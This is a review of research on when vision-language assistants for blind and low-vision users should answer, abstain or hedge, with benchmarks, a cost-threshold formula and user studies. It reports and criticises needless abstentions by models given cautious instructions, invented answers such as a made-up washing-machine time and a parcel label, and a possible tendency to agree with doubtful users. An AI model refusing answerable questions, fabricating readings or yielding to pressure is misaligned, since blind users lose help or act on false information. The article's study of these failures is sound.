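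Other developers have different rules about identifying faces. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan in a street photo, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to. GPT-4.1 only apologized, but Claude described two people walking in the foreground and explained that it could not identify them, so a blind user would at least know that the photo had worked. Claude's response shows that a model can follow a privacy rule without leaving the user to guess, though one photo of celebrities is little evidence of how these models treat private individuals.

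### Wording a policy refusal

A policy refusal needs to tell the user that the content is visible, which part the assistant is withholding and why, and how else they might get it. Suppose that someone photographs a visitor and asks who it is. Under a rule against naming people, the assistant could reply:

> "The photo is clear. It shows a man with short grey hair and a dark coat, standing at a door. I don't identify people from their faces, to protect their privacy, so another photo won't help. You could ask him his name, or call someone you trust to look."

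The opening sentence and the remark about another photo are the most important parts, because they stop the user from trying to fix a picture that has nothing wrong with it. The description gives the user the details that the rule allows. The last sentence is most useful when the user can't easily find out by speaking. With a letter, for example, the alternative might be a text-reading app or a trusted person. Blind users have not tested this wording, and frequent users would probably want a shorter version once they know the rule.

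Developers should reserve such a message for cases where a rule really applies. If a model cites privacy when the real trouble is blur, the user will abandon a photo that they could have improved. Where both problems are present, as they probably were with the licence plate, the reply has to mention both:

> "I don't read out licence plates, for privacy reasons. This one is also too blurred to read, so a closer photo would help if you plan to ask someone else."

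## Deciding whether the photo supports an answer

An assistant can misjudge a photo in two ways. It can answer when the photo doesn't contain the answer, which usually means inventing one, or it can abstain needlessly when the photo does contain it. Making a model more cautious reduces invented answers but nearly always adds needless abstentions, so developers have to measure both and decide how many needless abstentions they will accept to avoid invented answers.

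### How researchers score abstention

Researchers start with questions that people have labelled answerable or unanswerable, and record when the model abstains. The table's last column shows how a model that always abstained would score on VizWiz-LF, where 230 of the 600 questions are labelled unanswerable.

| Measure | Definition | Score for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall (R) | Share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains | 1.00 |
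| Abstention precision (P) | Share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions | 0.38 |
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either P or R is low | 0.55 |
| Needless-abstention rate | Share of answerable questions on which the model abstains | 1.00 |

A model that always abstained would be useless to a blind person, but its F1 of 0.55 would be higher than that of five of the six models in VizWiz-LF without special instructions. Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that never abstained would make the right decision on the 62% of questions that are answerable. Recall and the needless-abstention rate are the most useful pair of measures, since recall covers the unanswerable questions and the needless-abstention rate covers the answerable ones.

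### The 2024 baseline

Huh and colleagues asked their six models all 600 questions twice, once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to abstain. In that instruction, they told the model that it was helping blind and low-vision people and should not hallucinate. They defined a question as unanswerable if the image was too blurry, bright, dark, obstructed or badly framed to recognise, or if the relevant object or text wasn't visible.

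The counts below come from multiplying each model's published recall by 230, then using its published precision to work out how many other abstentions it made. Because the researchers rounded these rates, a count may be off by a few.

| Replies from | Correct abstentions (of 230), default | With instruction | Needless abstentions (of 370), default | With instruction | F1, default | With instruction |
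|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 189 | 202 | 97 | 135 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Gemini | 32 | 117 | 9 | 63 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA | 32 | 170 | 8 | 73 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 97 | 193 | 41 | 109 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| BLIP-2 | 37 | 168 | 31 | 117 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| InstructBLIP | 23 | 166 | 14 | 147 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Describers | 131 | – | 61 | – | 0.62 | – |

Gemini's recall rose from 0.14 to 0.51, while its needless-abstention rate rose from about 2% to 17%. It correctly abstained on 85 more questions but also declined to answer 54 more that were answerable. GPT-4V was already cautious and gained little. It made 13 more correct abstentions and 38 more needless ones, which raised its needless-abstention rate from about 26% to 36%. The experiment illustrates how an instruction to be careful tends to increase both correct and needless abstentions.

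Two other, more elaborate methods did no better. Having GPT-4V review and revise its own answers lowered its recall from 0.82 to 0.70. Having GPT-4 pick the most consistent of five Gemini replies left Gemini's recall at 0.13. Adding the instruction to this second method raised Gemini's recall to 0.54, barely more than with the instruction alone.

One user asked whether the left or the right side would turn off the oven. Of Gemini's five replies with the instruction, two said left, two said right and one said that the image was too blurry to tell. One of the "left" replies cited a power symbol and the other a button marked "OFF". There is no majority answer, but the disagreement is a good reason for the assistant not to answer. Some later methods use such disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

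Precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are, so precision measured on a test doesn't carry over to ordinary use. GPT-4V's default precision was 0.66 on a collection in which 38% of questions were unanswerable. In the VisionPal diaries, about 12% were. If GPT-4V had abstained there at the same rates on answerable and unanswerable questions, its precision would have been about 0.30, meaning that seven in ten of its abstentions would have been needless.

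### How reliable the labels are

All these scores depend on the crowd workers' labels being right. The describers, who had experience and took more time, often disagreed with those labels, answering 99 of the 230 questions labeled "unanswerable" and declining to answer 61 of the 370 others.

One question labelled "unanswerable" asked for the names of all the spices in a cabinet. Several crowd workers gave up, while others listed a few jars. The describer named the celery salt, oregano and other spices with readable labels, and said that the remaining jars had no visible label. That is a useful answer to most of the question. In another case, crowd workers disagreed about the brand of a pair of shoes, with some writing "vans" and others "keds". The describer replied that the image was blurry and the brand label wasn't showing. This question's "answerable" label seems to rest on guesses, and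 a model would have lost marks for cautiously abstaining.

The published figures on this disagreement are inconsistent. Huh and colleagues write that the describers and the crowd workers agreed on 52% of the 600 questions, but by the published counts, they agreed on 440, or 73%, which matches the describers' accuracy in the abstention test. The 52% may leave out the 131 questions that both groups considered unanswerable, since the 309 that both treated as answerable are 51.5% of the total.

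The role analysis and the abstention test disagree about GPT-4V's needless abstentions as well as its recall. In the role analysis, GPT-4V abstained on 38% of the answerable questions, while the abstention test implies 26%. If the role analysis is right, about half of GPT-4V's abstentions were needless, rather than a third. The role analysis also gives the describers' failure rate on answerable questions as 6%, but the count of 61 in 370 works out to 16%, so the 6% could be a misprint. Nothing published shows which of GPT-4V's figures is correct.

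Against the crowd labels, the describers' F1 of 0.62 is lower than GPT-4V's 0.73 and the 0.72 LLaVA scored with the instruction. These scores measure agreement with the crowd workers, so LLaVA's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it judged photos better than people who describe images for a living. A difference of a few points between two models probably means very little.

An assistant may also need to abstain because a photo that is good enough for a person is too difficult for the model. The official VizWiz labels for blind people's photos would count that abstention as needless, although the user is better off without the model's wrong answer. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses these labels, but for a second task, recognising dishes of food, it sets labels separately for each model. In the food task, a model should abstain if the right dish is not its top choice and ten independent attempts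 all fail.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the photo supported it. A model that names the usual contents of a blue tin will sometimes be right without having read the label. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five recent models on 4,751 questions with the images removed. For 46% of the questions, at least one model still answered correctly. Much of that was luck on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. On open-ended questions, which are closer to what blind users ask, the share was 17.5%.

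Testing pairs of images can reduce these problems. *VB* (2026) makes small, controlled edits to an image and checks whether the model's judgement changes only when the visible evidence does. It also requires the model to say why a question can't be answered, so the model gets less credit for abstaining by luck.

### Tests on blind people's videos

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested models on video that blind and low-vision people had recorded. They wrote 882 questions about 98 clips of household objects, among other things. A third were about an object's appearance, a third about where things were, and a third about things the clip didn't show, for which the correct reply was that there was not enough information.

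Seven open models scored between 56% and 78% on questions about appearance, but only between 7.7% and 17.7% on questions that couldn't be answered from the video. LLaVA-Video scored highest on appearance and lowest on unanswerable questions, so its skill at describing what the video showed did not make it better at declining to answer. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model replied "Amazon", although the clip didn't show it.

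The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video was insufficient to answer the question. Every model improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50% or less. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved far more, but they also began giving that reply to answerable questions.

The very low scores may exaggerate the problem. The question writers' instructions included "Is there an X in the image?" as a question whose correct answer was always that there was not enough information, so a model that replied "no" may have lost marks for a sensible answer. Inventing the writing on a parcel is still an error. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, that in an assistive tool, refraining from an answer is at least as important as giving one.

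Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABench*, tested stronger models on a larger collection of 761 videos totaling 47 hours. Blind people recorded or shared 530 of the videos, and trained annotators filmed the other 231 to imitate them. On questions about the videos, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6, while no open model scored above 39.5. The researchers report one score for all questions, so it doesn't show how often a model abstained correctly.

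A separate part of the test, closer to judging the photo itself, required the model to warn the user, without being asked, when something blocked the camera. GPT-5 scored 25.7, Gemini 27.1 and GPT-4o 24.3. These scores combine the timing of the warning with the quality of its wording. The models also saw only one frame at a time, so they may do better in an app that processes the whole video. Even so, a user couldn't have relied on any of them to mention a finger over the lens.

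In one example, a user asks for help checking the time remaining on a washing machine. The reference answer is to move the camera closer. GPT-5 replied that the display wasn't readable from that angle and gave directions for a better view. Gemini replied that 25 minutes remained. Liu and colleagues treat both replies as suitable for a blind user, Gemini's because it read out a time instead of pointing to the display. But if the display was unreadable, as the reference answer implies, Gemini made up the 25 minutes.

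Another user, standing on a fixed staircase, asked why the escalator wasn't moving. GPT-5 and Gemini corrected the mistake, but two open models suggested a malfunction or told the user to check with staff. The video showed enough to help the user, though not to answer the question as asked, and an assistant that only declined to answer would have left the user waiting on the stairs.

All of these models have successors, and the newest ones still differ greatly in how readily they guess. In October and November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the text questions it couldn't answer correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%.

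### Models that detect the gap but answer anyway

Darkness or blur is an obvious sign that a photo may not support an answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) covers a less obvious case, in which an ordinary, unedited photo lacks a particular detail. He and Chen had one model write questions about such photos, removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, and had another model check the unanswerable ones. A person who checked 100 of the test questions found 93 correctly labelled and explained. The final test has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable.

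The researchers used two prompts. One contained only the question, and the other began by asking, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer that question from the image.

| Models | Measure | Question only | Asked whether it is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Abstention recall | 11.4% | 78.0% |
| Eight open models | Needless-abstention rate | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | Abstention recall | 16.3% | 94.9% |
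| Three closed models | Needless-abstention rate | 2.0% | 31.6% |

So the models could often recognise an unanswerable question when asked to, but seldom said that it was unanswerable when they were asked to answer it. Before every reply, an app could ask the model whether the photo supports an answer, yes or no, but with the closed models this check would turn away almost a third of the questions that the photos could answer.

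He and Chen checked whether the information was present all along by examining the numbers a model computes before it writes its first word. They averaged these numbers separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a scale. Even when the prompt contained only the question, an answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one about 90% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They suggest that training rewards models so heavily for producing answers that this internal signal has little effect on the reply. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing how a model was originally trained.

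Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains the model to write A (answerable) or U (unanswerable) before anything else. The choice combines the internal signal with the model's ordinary probability of writing each letter. Further training discourages the rest of the reply from contradicting the letter. On the researchers' own test, the share of correct choices rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for a larger version. Scores on three standard visual tests fell by less than one point.

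The gains were much smaller on questions from other collections. The smaller model rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on one and from 50.6% to 55.4% on another, where guessing would score about 50%. Neither collection contains blind people's photos. To use this method in an assistant, a developer would almost certainly need to train the model on such photos, and would need to test it on others it hadn't seen.

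A model can also be right to abstain but give the wrong reason. One method in the comparison chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81% of questions, but gave a correct answer or a valid reason for abstaining on only 26%. It started every abstention with a fixed apology ending in "because", and the unmodified model completed the sentence. A blind user who acts on a false reason may take several photos trying to fix a problem that didn't exist.

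### Steering a model towards abstention

Steering changes a model's internal numbers as it runs, without retraining it. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a sparse autoencoder to break those numbers into separate features. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model processed a new question, they strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering ones. They made the change larger when the abstention features were already active, so that it would have less effect on answerable questions.

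The test used LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, and multiple-choice questions that included "Unanswerable" as an option. Listing that option makes abstaining easier than it is in conversation, where the model has to abstain without being offered the choice.

| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
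| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Best method based on the model's uncertainty | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

The instruction made the model abstain on nearly every question it should have, but the model also lost five in six of its correct answers. In VizWiz-LF, a similar instruction had worked well on an earlier version of LLaVA. The two tests used different questions and formats, so their results don't conflict, but they show that developers can't assume an instruction that worked in one test will be safe in another.

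Steering gave the best balance, but it was only 1.4 points ahead of an ordinary uncertainty method, and the model lost about one in six of its correct answers. On a second benchmark, where a model had to answer one version of a question and abstain on an unsolvable one, the instruction beat steering on two of the three sets of questions. Steering was weakest when the photo and question made sense together but the correct option was missing from the list. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that different causes of unanswerability probably need different signals. Their tests did not cover the blur, darkness or bad framing that occur in blind users' photos.

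### When an answer is worth the risk

How cautious an assistant should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which none of these measures accounts for. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the standard approach to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to set a confidence threshold when the penalty for abstaining is known.

Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is right. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining costs r. The cost r covers the trouble of taking another photo or finding someone to ask. On average, answering is worth

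p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

and abstaining is worth −r. The assistant should therefore answer if p(1 + c) − c is greater than −r, which gives

p > (c − r) / (1 + c)

The next table applies this to two questions. The costs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them with blind users.

| Question | c | r | Threshold | Value of answering when p = 0.70 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
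| What colour is this shirt? | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | Answer |
| Which medicine is this? | 20 | 0.2 | 19.8 / 21 = 0.94 | 0.70 − 6.00 = −5.30 | Abstain |

The assistant is equally sure in both cases, but should answer only one of them. Hildebrandt opens with a scenario of the second kind, in which a woman with two almost identical medicine boxes follows the AI's answer and later discovers it was wrong. With these values, answering is still worthwhile at 95% confidence. Some people may find that too risky for medicine, and they would need to set c higher. At c = 100, the threshold is just under 0.99.

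The penalty for abstaining, r, matters mostly when a wrong answer would do little harm. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, perhaps because the user is in a hurry and has already taken four photos, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.20 for the shirt but only from 0.94 to 0.92 for the medicine. If abstaining would be at least as bad as a wrong answer, the assistant should always give its best guess.

We can use the same reasoning to work out when the instruction in VizWiz-LF was worth using. Suppose the labels are right, the models' answers to unanswerable questions were all wrong, and their answers to the rest were all right. Each additional correct abstention then benefits the user by c − r, where c is the harm from a wrong answer, and each needless one harms the user by 1 + r. With r at 0.2, the instruction would have benefited Gemini's users if c was more than about 1. For GPT-4V's users, the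 threshold was between 3 and 4. Giving GPT-4V the same cautious instruction for every question would therefore have made it worse for questions about shirts and better for questions about medicines.

An assistant has to estimate c from the question and the photo, and it will sometimes get this wrong. "What is this?" could refer to a tin of soup or a bottle of tablets, and the colour of a shirt may matter a lot to someone dressing for a funeral. A mistake does less harm if the user is likely to catch it, as the diarist did with the impossible date on her salad. Letting users say that an answer is important would help. A sensible default is to assume high stakes whenever medicines, allergens, cooking or traffic might be involved. The formula leaves out tentative answers, which can reduce the harm from a mistake if the user takes the doubt seriously.

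### When the confidence estimate is wrong

The rule works only if p is accurate. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 answers given at 95% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is most dangerous on the questions that require the most caution. If a model's confidence is 95% but it is right only 70% of the time, it will pass the threshold for the medicine question and answer, with an average loss to the user of 5.3, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. The same overconfidence does no harm on the shirt question, because 70% is still well above the 40% threshold.

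Underconfidence makes a model abstain needlessly. A model that reports 85% confidence when it is right 97% of the time will refuse to name the medicine, although answering would be worth 0.37 on average. This mistake harms the user much less than overconfidence does, but a user who encounters it every day may reasonably stop using the assistant for medicines.

*Knowing When to Answer* (2026) points out that good calibration isn't enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. But if questions about medicines require more than 70% confidence and questions about shirts require less, it will answer every question about shirts and none about medicines, even when the label is sharp and well lit. To choose between photos, the model needs higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

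Developers can estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, from a percentage it states, or from disagreement among several replies. Hasanov and colleagues tried all of these on LLaVA-1.6. None raised the harmonic mean by more than about two points, so the estimates separated good answers from bad ones poorly on that model. Newer models may give better estimates, but the problem isn't limited to LLaVA-1.6. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) covers ten models that take several kinds of input. When the inputs truly conflicted, people abstained on about 98% of questions and no model on more than 82%. The models also abstained too often when the evidence was sufficient.

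Another approach is to state the penalties in the prompt. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a vision-language model 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, with an instruction to answer only if it is more than 80% confident. The formula gives the same threshold when c is 4 and r is 0. A prompt like this can specify how cautious the model should be, but it can't correct a model that is 95% confident in a misread label.

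If a model's confidence scores rank its answers well but are wrong as percentages, developers can choose a threshold for answering by testing it on questions with known answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this while limiting how many of the model's originally correct answers may be withheld. That limit applies to the questions used to set the threshold and may not hold for others. An assistant for blind users therefore needs a threshold based on blind people's photos, with separate checks for high-stakes questions. Each check needs many questions. If a model reads 95 of 100 medicine labels correctly, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so the test can't show whether it meets a 94% accuracy requirement.

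## Wording a partial or uncertain answer

An assistant that isn't sure enough to answer outright can still give a partial answer by reading out whatever is legible, give a tentative answer, or do both. If a photo of a soup carton shows the flavour in large letters above a smudged date, the assistant can state the flavour as fact and the date as a guess.

Partial answers can mislead when the question is about a list. Suppose someone with a celery allergy asks what is in the soup, and the last two lines of the ingredients are blurred. "Lentils, carrots, onions and salt" is accurate but incomplete, and a listener will take it for the whole list. The assistant needs to mention the unreadable lines before it starts reading: "I can only read the first part of the ingredients, so I can't rule out celery."

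A tentative answer works only if the listener notices the doubt and gives it the right weight. Studies with blind people suggest that this often doesn't happen.

### Detail, doubt and trust

Huh and colleagues had 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people judge replies from GPT-4V, Gemini and the human describers in VizWiz-LF. The raters ranked the three replies to each of 12 questions, then scored 36 replies for relevance, helpfulness, fluency and plausibility (how likely the reply was to be right). One group of sighted raters saw the photos and scored correctness instead of plausibility. One group of blind raters had a short description of each photo. The other two groups had only the questions and replies.

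All four groups ranked the replies from GPT-4V and the describers above Gemini's. But the blind raters gave all three sources high scores for plausibility, averaging 0.84 out of 1. The sighted raters who could see the photos scored Gemini's replies significantly lower than the others for correctness. In an automatic comparison with the crowd workers' answers, Gemini's accuracy was 0.46 and GPT-4V's was 0.68.

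In interviews, the blind raters said that detail made a reply seem more correct and that admissions of uncertainty made it seem less so. They trusted GPT-4V and the describers more for their detail, but less when they mentioned poor photos. Gemini was less accurate than GPT-4V and gave little detail, but it rarely expressed doubt, which helped it keep the raters' trust. The researchers didn't vary detail and doubt separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. The raters also had nothing at stake, and someone about to eat the cheese might listen more carefully.

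*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports similar habits among 15 blind people who were asked to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions. When participants had only one description of a picture, they flagged 24 claims in total, 13 for lack of detail and five for tentative wording. One participant considered a description of a bar chart very reliable because it didn't include words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

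Tone is a poor guide to how certain an answer is when a model uses the same tone whether the label in a photo is sharp or blurred. Judging by tone is reasonable with people because they tend to sound less sure when they are less sure.

### Warnings attached to wrong captions

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, tested whether the wording of a warning affects how much people believe a wrong caption. They first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets captioned by Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. They warned participants about errors and explained the confidence statements in the captions.

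Participants noticed these statements, and some laughed at them, but they still tended to believe the captions. One tweet from Hillary Clinton was about proving wrong people who say "our best days are behind us". Its photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman made sense of the caption by imagining an older skateboarder, and said she would probably have retweeted it. Yet she had said that she trusted the captions only 50%, and that she normally checked photos with her daughter before sharing them.

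The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each judged ten captioned tweets. Some captions emphasised the chance of being right, introducing the description with "There's an 80% chance that's" or "I'm really confident that's". Others emphasised the chance of error, with "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" or "There's a small chance I could be wrong". Each participant got one of these four styles throughout.

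The style made no significant difference to participants' overall trust in the captions. But when a caption didn't fit its tweet, people trusted it slightly less if the wording emphasised error (1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0). They also found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8). Using numbers rather than words made no significant difference. MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that emphasises the possibility of error and leave the choice between numbers and words to designers.

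The effect is small considering how blunt some of the warnings were. Three of the four ill-fitting captions had a stated confidence of 23% or less, and some participants heard of a 90% or 95% chance of a mistake. Across all styles, captions with high stated confidence scored 2.0 for trust and those with low confidence 1.96. The statistical tests also appear to treat several ratings from the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

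The error wording reduced trust only when the caption already seemed out of place, which is a more serious problem for photo questions. When a caption fitted its tweet, the same wording made the caption seem slightly more helpful, at 4.0 compared with 3.8. Some of those captions were also wrong. One, below a tweet asking for wildlife photos, described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. A misread flavour or date also usually sounds like something that would be on the packet, so a general warning may do little to protect a user from it.

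### Errors that come without a warning

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) studied an app that could decline to answer but couldn't express doubt. Twelve blind and low-vision people used it at home to identify 15 grocery items, including similar cans and bags. The app said "Don't know" if its confidence was below 40% or was spread too widely across the possible names. Otherwise it gave only a name, so an answer with 41% confidence sounded the same as one with 99%.

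Participants knew which 15 products they had and judged whether each name the app gave was right. Over 30 trials, the app gave each person an average of about seven wrong names. Participants noticed 49% of these errors on average, with no significant difference between the first round (51%) and the second (46%). Practice did not make them more accurate, but it cut their decision time from 6.8 seconds in the first round to 4.2 in the second.

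Participants couldn't rely on how certain they felt to tell whether a name was right. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a right name, and in 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 still disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

Hong and Kacorri attribute the missed errors to products that feel alike, such as Coke and Diet Coke. One woman had two cans of sparkling water, one apricot and one mango, and noticed a mistake only when the app called both apricot. If the app had said "apricot or mango" for the first can, she would have known which mistake to look for.

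The app was much simpler than a current vision-language model, but a plausible wrong name is still hard to notice. At home, nobody reminds users to look for mistakes, so they may well notice fewer than half of them. But they know what is in their own cupboards better than they know a researcher's box of groceries.

### What users ask for

Users ask for a hedged answer when the assistant is in doubt. These studies could still be read as a case for abstaining, since listeners make poor use of warnings. A woman in the VisionPal study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted the app to say, "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see", followed by what the object probably was. Another wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Her request concerned emotion, gender and eye colour, which the model may have withheld for policy reasons, so it is weaker evidence about blurred photos.

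Users differ in how much risk of error they will accept. One man in the study by MacLeod and colleagues preferred more information, even if it could be wrong, because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. The woman who believed the skateboard caption preferred less information, as long as she could rely on it. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would double-check anything about medicine but didn't care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. This is roughly what the answer threshold implies.

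Some of the six had ways of checking for uncertain answers. One liked to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and said the app corrected itself to maroon. The change could come from a more careful second look or from a tendency to agree with doubtful users, so it doesn't show which answer is right. Another took three or four photos from different angles and believed "bottle" after hearing it three times. More photos help if the first error came from a bad angle, but a model can also misread the same label the same way every time.

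People may want an assistant to admit doubt and still find a confident reply more convincing. A loss of trust can be appropriate, since a guess from a blurred photo deserves less trust than a clear reading. In the 2025 study, participants rated information as much less reliable when they could see where models disagreed, but 14 of the 15 still preferred seeing the disagreements to having a single description.

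The problem is harder for developers who train or choose models by asking people which replies they like. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to produce plausible replies rather than express uncertainty. Blind users' ratings could strengthen that tendency, because raters who can't see the photo can't penalise a confident mistake. Their ratings are valuable for judging relevance and length, but someone also has to check the reply against the photo.

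Admitting doubt too often is also a problem, because users who hear a warning about image quality every day will probably learn to ignore it. One VisionPal user gradually stopped cross-checking replies after many proved accurate. If she needs to check a particular date, the assistant has to make that warning stand out.

A partial or uncertain answer should also help the user decide what to do next. For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users. They describe AI tools as one part of a larger mix of apps, people and circumstances. A user who can turn to other apps and people can make good use of an uncertain answer, as long as it makes clear which detail needs a second opinion.

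### Words, percentages or alternatives

An assistant can express doubt in words ("probably"), as a percentage, or by naming the other possible answers. Chen and colleagues tested an extended version of the last method. They collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants got a single description, a list of all nine, or a merged description with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per picture to find unreliable claims.

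| What participants got | Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged | Sound claims flagged by mistake | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Participants found about five times as many real problems with the merged version as with a single description. They also wrongly flagged more correct statements, but these remained a small share of what they flagged. Participants probably found more problems partly because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The study didn't test whether participants could tell which version was right. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

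*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a similar result for ImageExplorer, a tool for exploring pictures by touch. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored the layers of an image than when they read a caption. In both cases, people had something to compare, which a warning alone doesn't provide.

However, comparing takes time, especially by ear. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list of nine too much to process, and 11 ranked the summary first. For a single detail on a carton, the assistant can do the comparison itself and say "13 or 18 March".

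Chen and colleagues also had participants rank four ways of showing how many descriptions supported a claim. The examples here describe the top of a coffee table.

| Indicator | Example | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for each model | Marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini) | 1.93 | 5 people |
| Percentage | Marble (56%) | 2.13 | 4 people |
| None | Marble or glass or wood | 2.80 | 4 people |
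| Words | Marble (moderately supported) | 3.13 | 2 people |

The verbal labels were the least preferred, and several participants called them ambiguous or confusing. Those who preferred no indicator found the plain sentence more natural to listen to. These preferences concern long descriptions. They don't show that people make better decisions with numbers, and the 2017 caption experiment found no such advantage.

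Percentages can also mislead. The 56% in the table means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, not that there is a 56% chance the table is marble. Models with the same weakness can agree on a wrong answer. A single model's confidence percentage is similarly misleading if the model is poorly calibrated, because "87%" sounds like a measurement even when it isn't based on one.

For a detail with two or three possible readings, short ranked alternatives are probably the best default. A user who hears "Probably apricot, possibly mango" about a can of fruit knows what else it might be, and can open the can and smell it. "I'm 70% sure it's apricot" leaves out the alternative. A percentage could still be a useful option for people who want one, if the developer has checked it against real results. Nobody seems to have compared ranked alternatives with simple hedges on blind people's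 own photo questions, so this recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

### Rewriting two replies about a blurred label

Suppose that a user photographs a carton and asks what it is and when it expires. The words "lentil soup" are large and sharp. The use-by date is blurred, and although the month is clearly March, the day could be 13 or 18. An over-confident assistant might reply:

> "This is a carton of lentil soup, a comforting choice for a cold day. It expires on 18 March."

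An over-hedged reply to the same photo might be:

> "I'm sorry, but the image seems a little blurry, so I can't be certain. This appears to be a carton of soup, possibly lentil. There may be a date, which might be 18 March, but I could be wrong. Please check the packaging to confirm."

Both would be better as:

> "It's lentil soup. The day in the use-by date is blurred, but it's either 13 or 18 March. The 13th is the safer date to go by unless you can check."

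The over-confident reply identified the soup correctly, so the new version still states that plainly. Only the day is uncertain, so the new version adds the possible reading that the assistant had left out without saying so. With both dates, the user can work out whether the blur matters. On 10 March the soup is within its date on either reading, and on 20 March it is past its date on either reading. The user needs to find out which date is right only if the current day falls between the two possible dates. The new version drops the remark about a cold day because it adds nothing to the answer, and several VisionPal users preferred neutral, factual language.

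The over-hedged reply has the opposite fault. It expresses doubt in every sentence, including about the soup, so the listener can't tell that the flavour is certain and only the day is unclear. The new version states the doubt once, next to the detail it affects, and drops the apology and the useless advice to check the packaging.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues make a similar slip in one of their model replies, which says the food is probably a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the nutritional label for allergens. That advice is useful only if the assistant offers to read the label. Their example about whether some fruit is ripe works better because it suggests checking the softness and smell.

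It also matters that the new reply mentions the blur before either date. A listener can stop the speech at any point, and someone who hears "18 March" first may put the carton back in the fridge before hearing the warning. When reading cooking instructions, the assistant should likewise give the warning before the blurred time or temperature, since a user may already be setting the microwave by the end of the sentence.

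Blind users have not tested this wording, and some would want it shorter. Its last sentence also works only when one reading is safer than the other. Going by the earlier date risks only wasting some soup. A blurred word in an ingredients list may have no safe reading, so the assistant should tell someone with an allergy that it can't read the word, without guessing.

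## Explaining what is wrong with the photo

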